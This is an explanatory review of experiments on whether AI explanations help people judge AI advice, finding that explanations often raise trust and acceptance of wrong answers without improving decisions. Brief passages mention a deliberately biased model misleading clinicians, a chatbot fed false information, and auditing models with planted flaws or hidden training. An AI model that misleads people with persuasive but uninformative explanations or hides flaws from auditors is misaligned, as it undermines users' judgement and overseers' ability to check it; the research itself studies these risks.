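In the early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. When the gap is that large, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their score, even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

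In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI were right 88% of the time, which is not a significant difference.

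On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference that doesn't show in the average. On the book reviews, people did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes when they saw explanations. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have learned to rely on the AI less.

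Doctors might be expected to do better than volunteers recruited online. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time. The experimenters then showed them predictions from an ordinary model and from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also got heat maps. Their accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

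| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps for the biased model highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but clinicians still followed the model. The heat maps' apparent benefit of about 2 points could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that heat maps are useless, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians worse off than with no AI.

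More recent evidence from medicine is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, a further gain that wasn't significant. This experiment was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias. In another of the eight, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation, and counterfactuals scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants weren't clinicians, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

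### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects as *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Giving people explanations made no significant difference.

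Explanations seem to raise how much people say they trust a system. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This analysis and the one on decisions cover different experiments, so their results can't be compared directly, but more trust without better decisions is what one would expect if explanations mainly persuade people.

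An average of no effect can still include tasks on which explanations help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose checking beforehand whether there is anything to gain:

possible gain = best accuracy using all the information in each case − best accuracy knowing only how common each answer is.

Suppose an ideal reader could tell whether a review is genuine 90% of the time. If people reach 85% unaided, an explanation can add at most 5 points. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the book and beer reviews and found that the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer that people hadn't already used. On fake hotel reviews, which people judge badly, heat maps raised accuracy by 10 points.

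Heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. The confidence intervals overlap, so most of the benefit may have been unrelated to the information the heat maps gave about the model. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more closely. An experiment that compares an explanation only with no explanation can't detect this, and a fake explanation is an easy control to add.

### Explanations written by language models

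Language models explain their answers without being asked, and they write well. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. The explanations argued that the answer was correct and made no claim to describe the model's computation. People agreed with Theta this often:

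| | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only Theta's answers, they agreed more with the wrong ones than with the right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what warranted trust requires.

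Over-reliance doesn't always mean worse results overall. If a model is right in a share q of cases, these figures imply that adding an explanation changes people's accuracy by

11.0 × q − 4.6 × (1 − q) percentage points,

which is positive whenever q is above about 0.3. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy would rise from about 63% to 72%. That is a real benefit, but they would do better still by accepting every answer. If the reason for keeping a person involved is to catch the remaining 10%, the explanation makes her worse at it.

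Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the step-by-step reasoning that newer models write. Their participants had finished high school and judged answers to hard entrance-exam questions in science and mathematics, which few of them could solve. There were five groups of 25. Each person saw eight answers, of which four were wrong. The percentages for wrong answers below follow from the published ones:

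| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides improve their judgement. The figures don't fully support this. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. Overall, it did as well as the two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and by that measure the group with no explanation did worst, at 47.3%. The two-sided arguments do look best for someone who mainly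 wants to avoid accepting wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a 10-point difference between groups could easily be due to chance.

### Why people accept wrong answers

One explanation is that the formula gave people too much to take in. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told some participants in their fourth experiment that the apartment with too many bathrooms was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People studying the weights had probably failed to notice that the apartment was odd. The visible eight-feature formula, which had the most to read, also gave the worst results on ordinary apartments.

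People may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how well Theta had justified its answers. With an explanation and no sources, right answers averaged 5.52 and wrong ones 5.51. Without an explanation, ratings were below 3. The participants evidently valued a justification but couldn't tell a good one from a bad one. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones.

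Checking takes effort, and many people don't do it. Of Kim's 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so opening them may not explain the whole difference. When Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI, only 17 of the answers they analysed, about 5%, mentioned using explanations to check its reasoning. More people said they used the highlighted words to read faster.

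*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern among people working with a chatbot that had been given false information to pass on. Those who were least misled tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the chatbot's response and then work more independently, while the most misled kept going back to the response.

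### Designs that reduce over-reliance

The more successful designs give people something to check the answer against, such as sources or contradictions in the explanation. Three of Theta's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. A developer could have a program highlight such contradictions, though this wouldn't help when an explanation is wrong but consistent.

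Asking people for their own answer first may help as well. In the third apartment experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. But the experimenters had also stopped showing the unusual apartments last, and that change might explain the improvement instead.

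Bansal and colleagues had limited success with showing people the case against an answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed less with advice the AI was unsure about, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. People who doubt an answer still need to be able to work out a better one.

Feedback may matter more than the form of the explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included conditions with feedback, in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people had both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to do better than either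 alone (*g* = 0.3), though the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

It makes sense that feedback would matter, because people can't learn which explanations accompany mistakes if nobody tells them about the mistakes. A radiologist who gets biopsy results might notice that the AI is usually wrong when its heat map highlights the edge of the image. However, the result with feedback rests on 24 measurements, and no study randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not. Feedback is also missing from many of the most important decisions. For example, a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

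### Auditors and developers

Afroogh and colleagues report that explanation methods have mostly helped developers find faults in their models, although the American defence programme that made the field prominent was meant to help end users. This is probably because developers can test an unreliable explanation before relying on it, while end users may have to act on it immediately. If a method produces 100 suggestions about what a model relies on and 20 are right, a developer who tests them all finds 20 real dependencies and loses some time on the other 80, but a doctor who has to act on each one during a consultation is misled 80 times.

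Most of the evidence about auditors comes from successes, such as the teams that found the flaw Anthropic had planted in a model, rather than from comparisons with auditors who lacked the tools. Guo and colleagues made such a comparison, using a language model, Qwen3-14B, in place of a human auditor. With or without a list of a model's most important sparse autoencoder features, the auditor had to decide whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the information needed, but showing them to the auditor raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and showing five raised it by 4. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification, this is an evaluation without people, and human auditors might use the features better or worse.

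Technical knowledge doesn't prevent over-reliance. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to place too much trust in models they were considering for use. Suh and colleagues cite a case of experts who greatly overestimated their understanding of explanation methods they had helped to design. Developers have an advantage over doctors and borrowers because they can change an input or switch off part of a network and see what happens. They lose this advantage if they read a sensible explanation and approve the model without running such tests.
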